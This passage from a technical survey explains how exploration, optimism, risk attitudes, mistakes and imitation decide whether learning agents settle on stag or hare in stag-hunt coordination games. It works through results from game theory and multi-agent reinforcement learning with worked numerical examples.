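Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, extend the result to learners with separate policies and different temperatures. They prove that in a stag hunt with p* above 1/2, at any quantal response equilibrium either both agents hunt stag with probability above p* or both do so with probability below 1/2. One agent can therefore move both from stag to hare by exploring enough. At a high temperature, that agent hunts stag about half the time, so its partner learns to hunt hare. When the first agent's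 temperature falls, its partner is hunting hare, so it learns to hunt hare too.

Leonardos and Piliouras also show that smooth Q-learners behave as if part of their reward came from choosing unpredictably. Policy gradient methods often add such a reward explicitly, as an entropy bonus. A bonus with weight T gives the same quantal response equilibria, so gradually removing it has the same effect as cooling.

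### Sudden jumps and permanent effects

A small change in temperature can cause a large change in behaviour. If the agents in the running example start at the stag equilibrium and the temperature rises slowly, their probability of hunting stag falls gradually to 0.88, then drops to 0.002 just above the critical temperature. Mathematicians call this kind of jump a catastrophe. Lowering the temperature again does not reverse the drop, because the agents are now in the hare basin. The outcome therefore depends on the highest temperature reached as well as the final one.

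Leonardos and Piliouras simulated changing exploration rates in a stag hunt with a = 3, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 1.5, where p* is 0.6. Exploration either started high and fell to zero, or started low, peaked halfway through and then fell to zero. Both schedules led to hare from every starting point, including those close to stag.

The loss from exploration can be arbitrarily large. Leonardos and Piliouras proved this with a family of stag hunts where a = 2M, b = 0, c = 2M − 1 and d = 2, which includes the running example at M = 2. The threshold is 2/3 for every M. Agents that start in the stag basin and explore little end with a reward of 2M, while agents that explore heavily for a while end with 2. Heavy exploration therefore divides the reward by M.

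The gain from exploration can be just as large. If b rises to 1.5 in the same family, p* falls to 1/3 and stag becomes risk-dominant. Agents that start in the hare basin then end with a payoff of 2 if they explore little and 2M if they explore heavily. In these games, exploration helps if the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the higher payoff and harms if it does not.

This suggests a way to free a population from a bad equilibrium. In *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020) consider a population that has settled on a wasteful technology although a better one exists. Each technology is worth more when more people use it, so nobody gains by switching alone. They propose raising the temperature just above its critical value, waiting for the population to settle, and then returning the temperature to zero. In their illustration, the share using the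 wasteful technology drops from 69% to 15% when the temperature crosses the critical value, and then to zero as the temperature falls.

A planner cannot directly set how much people experiment, but a tax can have the same effect as more experimentation. The equilibrium depends only on the ratio of payoffs to the temperature T, so taking half of everyone's earnings is equivalent to doubling T. The tax applies equally to both technologies, and the planner can remove it once the population has switched.

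The method works because the better technology in this model is also risk-dominant. It would do harm in the running example, where a temporary tax of 70% is enough to push stag hunters with a temperature of 0.1 past the critical temperature. They would switch to hare and keep hunting it after the tax ends. With a = 6 instead of 4, p* is 2/5 and the method works. At a critical temperature of about 0.73, the share of stag hunters jumps from 18% to 98%.

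A planner could also combine heating with a temporary change in rewards. A prosociality α of 1/4 lowers the threshold in the running example to 5/12, which makes stag risk-dominant. Heating and cooling would then lead the agents to stag from any starting point, and they would keep hunting it after α returned to zero.

Larger games may need more exploration to erase the effect of the starting point. In *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024) studied games with random payoffs and calculated the critical temperature, the level of exploration above which the starting point no longer affects the outcome. This temperature rises with the number of players and with how closely their payoffs agree. For many players with identical payoffs, it is about twice as high as in zero-sum games.

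*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) finds that exploration can also promote cooperation when the players' actions affect which game they play next.

### When averages hide the best joint action

Exploration can mislead agents even when they always share the same reward. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998) with a problem now known as the climbing game. The table shows the reward both agents receive. The last column is the first agent's average reward for each action when its partner chooses at random.

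| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **I play X** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **I play Y** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| **I play Z** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

Both agents do best when they both play X, but X looks bad to each of them because it earns a low reward with most of the partner's actions. Z has the highest average reward for both agents, so both learn to play it and earn 5. The second agent can then raise the reward to 6 by switching to Y, and the first can raise it to 7 by doing the same. They stop there because if either agent moved from Y to X alone, the reward would fall by 37.

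Researchers call this relative overgeneralization. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes it as overfitting to the suboptimal behaviour of other agents. The learner's estimate is accurate for its partner's current behaviour, but it is a poor guide to what the action would earn if the partner had also learned to coordinate.

The stag hunt has the same structure. Hare gives the higher average reward against a partner who chooses each action half the time, but stag has the higher maximum reward, 4 compared with 3. A learner that gave less weight to bad outcomes might therefore choose stag.

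### Learners that discount bad outcomes

The simplest optimistic learner never lowers an estimate. In any stag hunt, its estimates approach *a* for stag and *c* for hare, so it ends up choosing stag. Most methods are less extreme, and the running example shows how far each one moves the threshold.

Hysteretic Q-learning uses a normal learning rate when a reward is higher than expected and a smaller one when it is lower. Let r be the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger. Both actions earn their higher reward when the partner hunts stag, so bad outcomes count only r times as much as good ones. With small steps, the estimates settle as if the partner hunted stag with probability p/(p + r(1 − p)). Stag therefore has the higher estimate when

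p/(1 − p) > r × p*/(1 − p*).

The method multiplies the odds at the threshold by r. In the running example these odds are 2 to 1, so r = 0.1 reduces them to 0.2 to 1, which lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/6. A 50/50 start then leads to stag. With b = −100 in the earlier table, the odds are 101 to 1, and a 50/50 start leads to stag only if r is below 1/101.

The same formula shows why a suitable r depends on how the partner explores. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that researchers have attributed some failures of hysteretic learners to this dependence.

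Lenient learners, which Liviu Panait, Keith Sullivan and Sean Luke proposed in 2006, are optimistic at first and gradually come to value actions by their average reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one version.

1. Each action in each situation has its own temperature, which starts high.
2. If a reward is higher than expected, the agent always raises its estimate.
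3. If a reward is lower than expected, the agent lowers its estimate only with probability e^(−Kθ), where θ is the temperature and K a constant.
4. After each update, the agent multiplies the temperature by a number slightly below 1.

This temperature controls how often the agent ignores bad outcomes, not how randomly it acts. If the agent accepts 5% of downward updates for both actions, its threshold in the running example is 1/11. As the temperature falls, the agent accepts more of these updates, and the threshold rises back to 2/3. Leniency therefore has to last until the partner hunts stag more than two thirds of the time. The exploration rate must also be below 2(1 − p*) by then, or the agents will return to hunting hare.

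Optimism is risky when rewards are random. Suppose that a joint stag hunt succeeds only half the time, yielding 4 or nothing. Its average value is 2, so each hunter would do better to switch to hare, which yields 3 while the other hunts stag. A learner that ignores low rewards still values stag at 4, because it cannot tell an unlucky hunt from an uncooperative partner. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a dilemma for lenient learners, which can stay lenient and be misled by lucky rewards, or learn averages and fall back into relative overgeneralization. Its proposed method keeps a range of acceptable rewards for each kind of action and uses it to filter out the penalties of failed coordination.

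Frequency-maximum Q-learning, or FMQ, which Spiros Kapetanakis and Daniel Kudenko introduced in 2002, takes account of how often an action earns its best reward. The agent scores each action by

Q + w × F × R,

where R is the highest reward the action has earned, F is the fraction of the time it earned that reward, and w is a weight. The agent then chooses between actions by Boltzmann exploration, using these scores in place of the estimates. In the climbing game with a partner that acts at random, X scores highest for both agents if w is above 6.

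In the running example, stag scores 4p + 4pw and hare scores 2 + p + 3pw, so the threshold is 2/(3 + w). It falls to 1/2 at w = 1 and to about 0.15 at w = 10. FMQ lowers the threshold here only because hare, like stag, sometimes yields less than its best reward. If hare yielded 2 whatever the partner did, the threshold would be 1/2 for any w, the same as for an ordinary Q-learner.

Zhao and colleagues applied optimism to policy gradient methods, which compare each reward with the policy's average. The optimistic version sets every negative difference to zero, so agents learn only from better-than-average outcomes. It beat strong baselines on 13 of 19 cooperative tasks and matched them on the rest.

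A 50/50 policy in the running example averages 2.25. Compared with this average, hunting stag earns 1.75 more when the partner hunts stag and 2.25 less when the partner hunts hare. Hunting hare earns 0.75 more when the partner hunts stag and 0.25 less when the partner hunts hare. Averaging these differences puts hare ahead by 0.5. Setting the negative differences to zero raises the averages to 0.875 for stag and 0.375 for hare, which puts stag ahead by 0.5. In this game, this change favours stag from every starting probability above zero if the agents know their average reward exactly.

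### Optimism as a preference for risk

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these methods are mostly heuristics and offer a single principle behind them. Their agents value an uncertain reward R at

(1/β) ln E[e^(βR)],

where E is the average over possible outcomes. As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. A positive β gives more weight to high rewards, which makes the agent risk-seeking, and a negative β gives more weight to low ones, which makes it risk-averse.

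Applied to a stag hunt, the formula gives the usual threshold with each payoff x replaced by e^(βx):

p*(β) = (e^(βd) − e^(βb)) / (e^(βa) + e^(βd) − e^(βb) − e^(βc)).

| β | Attitude | Threshold in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Risk-averse | 0.96 |
| −0.5 | Risk-averse | 0.88 |
| 0 | Risk-neutral | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | Risk-seeking | 0.37 |
| 1 | Risk-seeking | 0.16 |

A 50/50 start leads to stag if β is above about 0.28. Very risk-seeking agents choose stag because they compare only the best outcomes, 4 for stag and 3 for hare, while very risk-averse agents choose hare because they compare only the worst, 0 for stag and 2 for hare. Mohammadi and colleagues find that risk attitudes have effects in the same direction in large evolving populations.

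Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithms on tasks in which all agents receive the same reward. The algorithms coordinated more reliably than risk-neutral learners and earlier optimistic methods. In a stag hunt, however, agents receive different rewards when their choices don't match, so if an optimistic agent's partner never learns to cooperate, only the optimistic agent suffers the loss.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) pairs standard learners with agents based on prospect theory, a model of human attitudes to risk in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily. In a one-round stag hunt, most pairings reached stag, but pairs of standard learners were an exception. The threshold in this game is 1/2, so a standard learner has no reason to prefer either action against a partner equally likely to play either, and small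 differences between learners can decide the outcome.

### Risk-averse agents in a dynamic stag hunt

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) tested risk aversion in a stag hunt that unfolds over time, in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Two agents move around a 9 × 9 grid for 75 steps. Hares are near the agents' starting points, and stags are in the corners. Each agent picks up a hare or a stag, and when the two agents interact, they receive payoffs of a = 4, b = 0 and c = d = 2. They then return to a starting point and can hunt again.

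After 5,000 training episodes, the least risk-averse agents hunted stag and earned a combined reward of about 60 per episode, while the most risk-averse agents hunted hare and earned about 20. A joint stag hunt gives only twice the reward of a joint hare hunt, so the threefold gap means the risk-averse pairs also completed fewer interactions or more often failed to match. Risk-neutral agents and agents that computed Nash equilibria also hunted stag, and their rewards fell between those of the other two groups.

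Gonzales and colleagues describe hare as the risk-dominant outcome, but with these payoffs p* is exactly 1/2. If the partner chooses each action half the time, stag yields 4 or 0 with equal probability and hare always yields 2. A risk-neutral agent is therefore indifferent, and any risk aversion makes hare the better choice. The grid also makes stag less attractive, because the agents have to walk to the corners.

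The results come from a single training run per setting. The paper also uses its risk parameter τ inconsistently, with higher values meaning more risk aversion in the theory but less in the experiments. The results fit the second reading, because the agents with high τ behaved like the risk-neutral ones.

The researchers then made the partner unreliable. With probability δ at each step, it ignored its policy and took a fixed action, such as always moving in the same direction. The risk-averse agents kept most of their original reward at every level of δ, while the stag hunters' rewards fell sharply.

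This comparison measures the fraction of reward that agents keep, which favours agents whose reward was lower to begin with. A pair that keeps a third of 60 earns as much as a pair that keeps all of 20. In the one-round game with the same payoffs, hunting stag earns 4(1 − δ) on average if the partner hunts hare with probability δ. This is more than the 2 earned by hunting hare as long as δ is below 1/2. Risk aversion made the agents' rewards more predictable, but an agent can be less robust by this measure and still earn more.

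Risk aversion had a clearer benefit in Overcooked, the cooking game, and did not substantially reduce the agents' rewards with their training partners. When the partner deviated 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their reward, while the risk-neutral and least risk-averse agents kept less than 40%. With partners they had not trained with, moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as partners trained to compute Nash equilibria.

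*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) offers an explanation for such benefits. It studies shared tasks in which an agent may leave the work to its partner, and proves that this free-riding becomes less common at equilibrium as agents grow more averse to the risk that their partner will deviate. A free-rider loses a lot if its partner stops working, so a cautious agent does more of the work itself. In a stag hunt, however, an agent cannot make up for a missing partner, so the cautious choice is to hunt hare.

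## Which equilibrium lasts when agents keep making mistakes

A group that has learned to hunt stag can later switch to hare if its members keep adapting to one another and occasionally choose the wrong action. Evolutionary game theorists therefore ask which equilibrium a population plays most over a very long period, rather than where one run of learning ends. In the running example, the standard answer is hare, even if everyone starts by hunting stag. The answer can change with how agents make mistakes, whom they meet, how they value risk, and whether they work out a best reply or copy whoever is doing well.

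### Counting mistakes

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population whose members play a game with one another repeatedly. The action that currently earns more spreads, but agents may also switch at random in every period. In Young's (1993) *The Evolution of Conventions*, agents have less information. Each one chooses its best reply to an incomplete record of others' past actions, and occasionally makes a mistake.

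If agents never make mistakes, a population that reaches all-stag or all-hare stays there. Mistakes let it move from any state to any other, so it eventually visits both, and the long-run share of time it spends at each doesn't depend on where it began. An outcome is stochastically stable if that share stays above zero as the mistake rate goes to zero. In a coordination game with two equilibria, usually only one is stochastically stable.

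The equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave lasts longer. Take 30 agents with p* = 2/3, and let one agent at a time reconsider its action. From all-hare, 20 agents must switch to stag by mistake before stag is as good a reply as hare. From all-stag, ten mistaken switches to hare are enough. If an agent that reconsiders picks the worse action with probability μ, each additional mistake needed multiplies the probability of leaving an equilibrium by roughly μ. In this process, the population spends exactly ((1 − μ)/μ)^10 times as long at all-hare as at all-stag.

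Starting at stag only delays this. With μ = 0.1, which corresponds to an exploration rate of 0.2, about three of the 30 agents typically hunt hare by mistake at any moment, and stag remains the better reply. But about one time in 2,200, ten or more do so at once. Hare is then at least as good a reply, and the others are likely to follow. Returning to stag would require 20 agents to hunt stag by mistake at once, which has a chance of about one in 9 trillion. The exploration limit derived earlier, 2/3 in this game, describes average behaviour and doesn't account for many agents making mistakes at the same time.

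The table shows the average waits, in single revisions.

| Mistake rate μ | Time at all-hare relative to all-stag | Wait to leave stag | Wait to leave hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 billion to 1 | 18,000 | 60 trillion |
| 1% | 9 × 10^19 to 1 | 19 trillion | 2 × 10^33 |

Stag lasts for about 600 revisions per agent when the mistake rate is 10%, and would outlast any real population at 1%. Rarer mistakes make the long-run prediction of hare sharper, but they also delay the switch from stag to hare.

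### Long waits and close neighbours

The wait also grows very quickly with the size of the population. With 300 agents and a 10% mistake rate, leaving stag takes 100 mistakes at once and more than 10^28 revisions on average. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that in large populations where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the equilibrium people play depends largely on history. For such a population, the basins of attraction are a better guide than stochastic stability.

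Ellison answers the problem of long waits by noting that people often interact with only a few neighbours. Suppose the 30 agents stand in a circle and each plays only with the agents on either side. If one neighbour hunts stag and the other hunts hare, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5. A single mistaken hare hunter therefore gives both its neighbours a reason to switch to hare. If either of them reconsiders before the mistaken agent does, two hare hunters end up side by side, and each has a reason to keep hunting hare. The pair then grows at both ends as the agents next to it reconsider and switch.

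With a mistake rate of 1%, hare spreads around the whole circle in fewer than 600 revisions on average, compared with 19 trillion when everyone meets everyone. The circle also makes switching from hare to stag harder relative to switching from stag to hare. A hare hunter in the circle prefers stag only if both neighbours hunt it, so the switch to stag requires every second agent to make a mistake, 15 in all, while the switch to hare requires only one mistake.

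Local interaction speeds up the spread of the risk-dominant action, whether that is stag or hare. If a rises to 6, p* is 2/5, and one stag-hunting neighbour out of two is enough to make stag the better reply. Stag then spreads around the circle just as hare did.

*Coordination and local interaction* (1998) found a similar contrast in an experiment with people. Subjects repeatedly played a three-player game with a payoff-dominant and a risk-dominant equilibrium. Fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while subjects who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one.

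Limited information can also shorten the wait. In Young's model, the number of mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium depends on how many past plays each agent looks at. If each looks at five, leaving hare takes four mistakes and leaving stag takes two, regardless of population size.

### When mistakes depend on the situation

The counting argument assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996) questioned this in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. If mistakes are experiments, agents who all earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment, while agents at the worse equilibrium might do so in the hope of reaching the better one.

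Their example has a = 8, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 6. This isn't quite a stag hunt, because c is below d, but the same reasoning applies. The threshold is 3/5, so with equal mistake rates the population ends up at the equilibrium that pays 6. Suppose instead that the mistake rate is μ when the action played there is the better reply, and μ^k when the other action is. In a large population, the prediction then switches to the equilibrium that pays 8 if k is above 3/2.

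In the running example, leaving hare takes 20 mistakes with probability μ each, so its probability is about μ^20. Leaving stag takes 10 mistakes with probability μ^k each, so its probability is about μ^(10k). Stag is harder to leave if 10k exceeds 20, so the critical value of the exponent k is 2.

Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that, for any long-run distribution possible without mistakes, such as 30% of the time at all-stag and 70% at all-hare, some choice of small mistake rates brings the population as close to it as desired. Mistakes therefore single out one equilibrium only if something limits how the mistake rate varies between situations.

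Bergin and Lipman point out that the counting argument still holds if the rates remain constant multiples of one another as they go to zero. But this result concerns the limit, and at higher rates a constant multiple can change which equilibrium lasts longer. Suppose the 30 agents make mistakes 100 times less often in the stag basin than in the hare basin. With rates of 10% at hare and 0.1% at stag, the probability of leaving hare is around 10^−20 and that of leaving stag is around 10^−30, so stag lasts longer. Hare lasts longer only once the rate at hare falls below about 1%.

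Whether varying mistake rates help stag also depends on why they vary. Bergin and Lipman mention the argument that mistakes should be rarer when they lose more payoff. In a stag hunt whose risk-dominant equilibrium is hare, this makes hare more durable, because a lone mistake loses 2 at the hare equilibrium and only 1 at the stag equilibrium. Under the logit rule, the softmax choice described earlier, the difficulty of leaving an equilibrium at low noise depends on the total expected loss from the mistakes needed to leave it. For 30 agents, that total is 21 for hare and 5.5 for stag, a ratio of almost four to one, compared with two to one when all mistakes are equally likely.

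The economist Ille reaches a compatible conclusion for two-action coordination games in which the mistake rate and how many past plays an agent consults both depend on the potential loss. Young's prediction holds if the payoffs have a certain symmetry or if only relative losses matter, but otherwise it may fail. So the serious threat to the hare prediction is that contented agents stop experimenting, rather than that agents avoid errors that could lose them a lot.

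### Copying whoever does well

In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) model agents who pair off at random, in a population that moves towards the action that actually earned more on average. In symmetric two-action coordination games, this process selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium as the mistake rate goes to zero, and does so relatively fast.

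Suppose everyone hunts hare, and two agents switch to stag by mistake and happen to meet. They earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2. If all agents then copy the more successful action, the whole population switches to stag. Moving the population from hare to stag therefore takes two mistakes, however many agents there are.

Leaving stag takes more mistakes than leaving hare. Suppose seven of 30 agents hunt hare by mistake and each is paired with a stag hunter. The hare hunters earn 3, while the 23 stag hunters average about 2.8 because seven of them hunted alone, so the population copies hare. With only six hare hunters, stag does at least as well on average however the agents are paired. The number of mistakes needed grows with the population and stays at about a fifth of it.

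The wait is also short. With 30 agents that all reconsider in every period and a mistake rate of 1%, a suitable combination of mistakes occurs about once in 700 periods.

These agents get to stag because they imitate what did well this time, without computing what they would earn by switching. An agent that computed its best reply to two stag hunters among 30 would keep hunting hare.

Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, shows that the result depends on the number of agents and on when they revise. In very small populations, one mistaken hare hunter can be enough to make stag look worse. In the running example, this happens when there are fewer than five agents, and hare is then stochastically stable. In large populations, the result holds if everyone revises at the same time. If agents revise one at a time and the mistake rate is low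 but fixed, a large enough population spends nearly all its time with most members hunting hare. With many agents, lucky and unlucky meetings average out, so imitators see roughly the payoffs that a best-replying agent would calculate.

Playing more rounds before each revision also makes it much less likely that the two mistaken stag hunters will beat the hare hunters' average by luck. With five rounds, they would have to meet in at least three, and the chance of that is about one in 2,600. With eleven rounds, their chance of beating the average falls to about one in 1.5 million.

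*Random matching in adaptive dynamics* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2009) uses this to explain why the two models disagree. For any fixed number of rounds, making mistakes rare enough leads to stag, because a lucky sequence of meetings needs no further mistakes and so becomes more likely than even one more mistake. For a fixed mistake rate, adding rounds generally makes the population behave as if it responded to expected payoffs, which in this game means hare. Neither limit alone describes a real population, so one has to compare how unlikely the lucky meetings are with how unlikely the extra mistakes are.

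### Populations that like risk

Agents that compute best replies can also favour stag if they give enough weight to its high payoff. Mohammadi and colleagues study populations that value rewards by the entropic risk measure, the formula given earlier for optimistic learners. A positive β means risk-seeking, and for small β the measure is close to the average reward plus β/2 times the variance. Rewards are uncertain because the agent doesn't know which member of the population it will meet.

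Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, in a large enough population whose members best-reply with occasional mistakes, stag is the only stochastically stable outcome if the threshold p*(β) is below 1/2, and hare is if it is above 1/2. Since p*(β) is the usual threshold with e^(βx) in place of each payoff x, it equals 1/2 when

e^(βa) + e^(βb) = e^(βc) + e^(βd).

With y = e^β, the condition in the running example becomes y⁴ + 1 = y³ + y². One solution is y = 1, the risk-neutral case, where the threshold has to be worked out separately. The only other positive solution satisfies y³ = y + 1, which gives y ≈ 1.325 and β ≈ 0.28. This is the same β at which learners that start at 50/50 switch to stag.

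Under the variance approximation, a modest taste for risk is enough to offset stag's lower average reward. Against a partner who plays 50/50, stag averages a reward of 2 with a variance of 4, while hare averages 2.5 with a variance of 0.25. The two are equally attractive when 2 + 2β = 2.5 + 0.125β, or β ≈ 0.27.

| β | p*(β) | Mistakes to leave all-hare | Mistakes to leave all-stag |
|---|---|---|---|
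| −0.5 | 0.88 | 27 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.28 | 0.50 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 12 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 5 | 26 |

A population of 30 risk-averse agents (β = −0.5) would leave the stag equilibrium after four simultaneous mistakes, while a risk-seeking population of the same size (β = 1) could withstand 25.

If agents follow the logit rule instead, the switch happens at a higher β. The same kind of calculation gives y³ = y + 2, or β ≈ 0.42. Between 0.28 and 0.42, leaving hare takes fewer mistakes than leaving stag, but those mistakes reduce an agent's payoff more and are therefore less likely.

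Every stag hunt has exactly one such switching point under either rule, because stag has the higher payoff when both players choose it and hare has the better worst case. If stag is already risk-dominant, the switching point is negative. With a = 6 and best replies with mistakes, it is about −0.12, so a population more risk-averse than that would abandon stag even though p* is only 2/5 for risk-neutral agents.

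Mohammadi and colleagues show that an equilibrium is stochastically stable, whatever the agents' attitude to risk, if it has the higher payoff and a worst case at least as good as the other's. They also extend the theory to symmetric games with more than two actions. In large populations where agents choose best replies but sometimes make mistakes, sufficiently risk-seeking agents select an equilibrium that meets a stronger version of payoff dominance, if there is one.

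A designer using this result would have to choose β to suit the payoffs, because multiplying all payoffs by ten divides the switching point by ten. Near the switching point, the population may also have to be very large before the theorem applies. These results concern the long run, so a risk-seeking population that starts at hare may still take a very long time to leave it. With β = 0.5, moving from hare to stag takes 12 simultaneous mistakes, more than the ten that a risk-neutral population needs to leave stag.

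### When this applies to trained agents

Stochastic stability is relevant to learning agents if they keep adapting to one another, keep making random choices that are at least partly independent, and do both for long enough. Independent Q-learners that keep learning after deployment, with a constant exploration rate, could meet all three conditions. If 30 such agents behaved like the population above, with a mistake rate of 10%, a stag convention would collapse after each agent had revised its choice about 600 times. A designer could not assume that the convention would last just because the agents were following it when training ended.

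The theory is of little use for predicting the outcome of a single training run that ends with fixed policies. The run may be far too short for a rare accident to matter, so the outcome depends on the starting policy and the update rule. Once the policies are fixed, the agents may still act at random now and then, but no agent changes its behaviour in response, so one that hunts hare by mistake spoils only that one hunt.

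Lowering exploration during training has a similar result. If the mistake rate falls fast enough, the population can stay permanently in whichever basin it occupies. Bergin and Lipman cite work by Lawrence Blume that found several possible long-run outcomes when agents experiment less in states they have visited more often. Policy gradient learners without an entropy bonus behave somewhat like this. As a policy approaches always hunting stag, it samples hare less often, so the random variation in its updates shrinks. The learners may then never switch to hare, even if hare is easier to reach in principle.

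Mistake counting also fails for symmetric self-play, because all copies share one policy. One copy's random action doesn't give it a separate, lasting behavior for the other copy to respond to. The randomness that matters comes from the rewards sampled for each update, and an unlucky batch changes every copy at once. Adding agents that share parameters therefore doesn't protect stag the way adding independent agents does, although larger batches make the updates less noisy. Independent agents can also lose some of this protection if a common fault or an unusual input causes many of them to make the same mistake at once.

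Some training methods copy the parameters of the agents that score best. Agents trained this way are closer to Robson and Vega-Redondo's imitators than to agents that best-reply, so the outcome can depend on how many matches each score is based on. With only a few matches, two stag hunters who happen to meet each other can score highest, and stag hunting can then take over a population that hunts hare. If scores were averaged over many random partners, the same two agents would earn less than everyone else and the method would discard them.

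## Neural-network learners in games that unfold over many steps

In the one-round stag hunt, an untrained policy hunts stag about half the time, because stag is one of only two actions. In a game that lasts many steps, hunting stag means finding the animal and reaching it at the same moment as the partner. An untrained neural network mostly wanders and does this only by accident. The rewards it collects while wandering determine which behaviour it learns first.

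Suppose two agents wander at random over a grid of 25 squares, one of which holds a stag that takes two hunters to catch. When one agent steps onto the stag's square, the other is there too about one time in 25. The first agent's expected payoff from hunting stag is therefore the same as in a one-round game with a partner who hunts stag 4% of the time. In the running example, 4% is far below the threshold, which is 2/3 for selfish agents and 1/6 for agents with α = 0.5. Learning here starts far from the 50/50 partner that risk dominance assumes.

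A longer game also has many more payoffs that, like b and c, nobody receives at either equilibrium, because agents can be partly trained or uncoordinated in many ways. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that all of these payoffs can influence which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Four games with prosocial agents

In 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer tested prosociality in four longer games. Their agents started from random policies and learned by policy gradient while playing each other.

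| Game | Safe behaviour | Risky behaviour | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | Pick up plants for 1 point each | Step on the stag together for 5 points each | An agent alone on the stag loses g points |
| Harvest | Pick young plants for 1 point | Wait for mature plants, which give both agents 2 points | The partner picks the plant while it is young |
| Escalation | Leave the path early | Keep stepping onto the lit square together for 1 point each per step | If one agent leaves, the other loses a multiple of the streak's length |
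| Escalation Pong | End the rally early | Keep the rally going for 1 point each per hit | If one agent drops the ball, the other loses points in proportion to the rally's length |

The first three games take place on a 5 × 5 grid. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag always moves towards the nearest agent but cannot catch one that keeps moving away. In Harvest, up to four plants grow at a time and each lives for 20 steps on average. In Escalation Pong, the agents see only the raw pixels of the Atari game's screen.

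As in the one-round game, larger penalties generally led to less cooperation, and prosocial agents cooperated more. But prosociality helped less in Markov Stag Hunt than in the other games, and it helped less in Harvest when the risk was extremely high.

In the two Escalation games, rewards changed smoothly with the penalty and with prosociality. In the other two, pairs tended to cooperate either always or never. The difference arises because Escalation is a series of stag hunts, each slightly riskier than the last. Suppose a broken streak of L steps costs the abandoned agent 0.9L. Counting only the next reward, the decision to continue has a = 1, b = −0.9L and c = d = 0, so

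p* = 0.9L / (1 + 0.9L).

The threshold is 0.47 after one step, 0.82 after five and 0.90 after ten. Agents can learn to stay together for five steps without learning to do so for ten, and each small improvement in reliability makes a slightly longer streak worthwhile. With α = 0.5, every threshold is half as high and stays below 1/2 no matter how long the streak is.

### Why one prosocial agent was enough in Harvest

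Making only one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but had little effect in Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this difference to what happens during early, random play.

In Harvest, a wandering agent often finds a mature plant without having waited for it. An agent that picks plants at random earns 1.75 points per plant if plants spend three quarters of their lives mature, and 1.25 if they spend only a quarter. Neither figure is an equilibrium payoff, but agents discover mature plants much more easily in the first case. When one agent starts to wait, more plants survive to maturity, and the other agent soon learns what they are worth.

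In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent, so it usually meets that agent alone. A joint catch requires the other agent to wander onto the same square at the same time. If the chance of that is 4%, stepping on the stag is better than stepping aside only when the penalty g is below about 0.21 for a selfish agent, or 0.43 for a prosocial agent with α = 0.5. At higher penalties, even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag.

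If both agents are prosocial, the one the stag is not chasing has an extra reason to join the hunt, because this spares its partner the penalty. With α = 0.5, the value of joining rises from 5 to 5 + g/2. But the agent still has to reach the right square before it can learn this. In a variant where the stag ran away from the agents, they never learned to hunt it, even with moderate penalties.

### Finding cooperation by changing the rewards

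Tang and colleagues used similar games in 2021 to test reward randomization, which trains agents on altered payoffs and then selects the pair that does best in the original game. In their Monster-Hunt, the stag is replaced by a monster that chases the nearest agent. Agents earn 5 points each if they catch the monster together. An agent loses 2 points if it meets the monster alone and earns 2 if it eats an apple.

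With these payoffs, a one-round game would have p* = 4/7 for selfish agents and 2/7 for agents with α = 0.5. Agents that start at 50/50 should therefore learn to cooperate if they share rewards. On the grid, however, agents trained on a shared reward earned clearly less than those trained with reward randomization.

Five other methods also fell short:

- ordinary policy gradient;
- population training, which trains as many pairs as reward randomization does, but on the original rewards, and keeps the best;
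- a bonus for visiting rarely seen situations;
- MAVEN, a method for exploring as a team;
- DIAYN, which first trains a varied set of skills without using the game's rewards.

Reward randomization here varies the points for three events: catching the monster together, eating an apple and meeting the monster alone. One altered game gave 5 points for a joint catch, nothing for apples and 2 points for meeting the monster alone. Agents trained on it often moved to the same corner and waited. Because the monster chases the nearest agent, two agents standing on one square catch it together without coordinating their movements. Further training on the original rewards always led to the best strategy, in which the agents meet first and then go after the monster side by side.

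In Escalation, removing the penalty for a broken streak was enough for agents to learn to stay together for as long as possible, which is also the best strategy in the original game.

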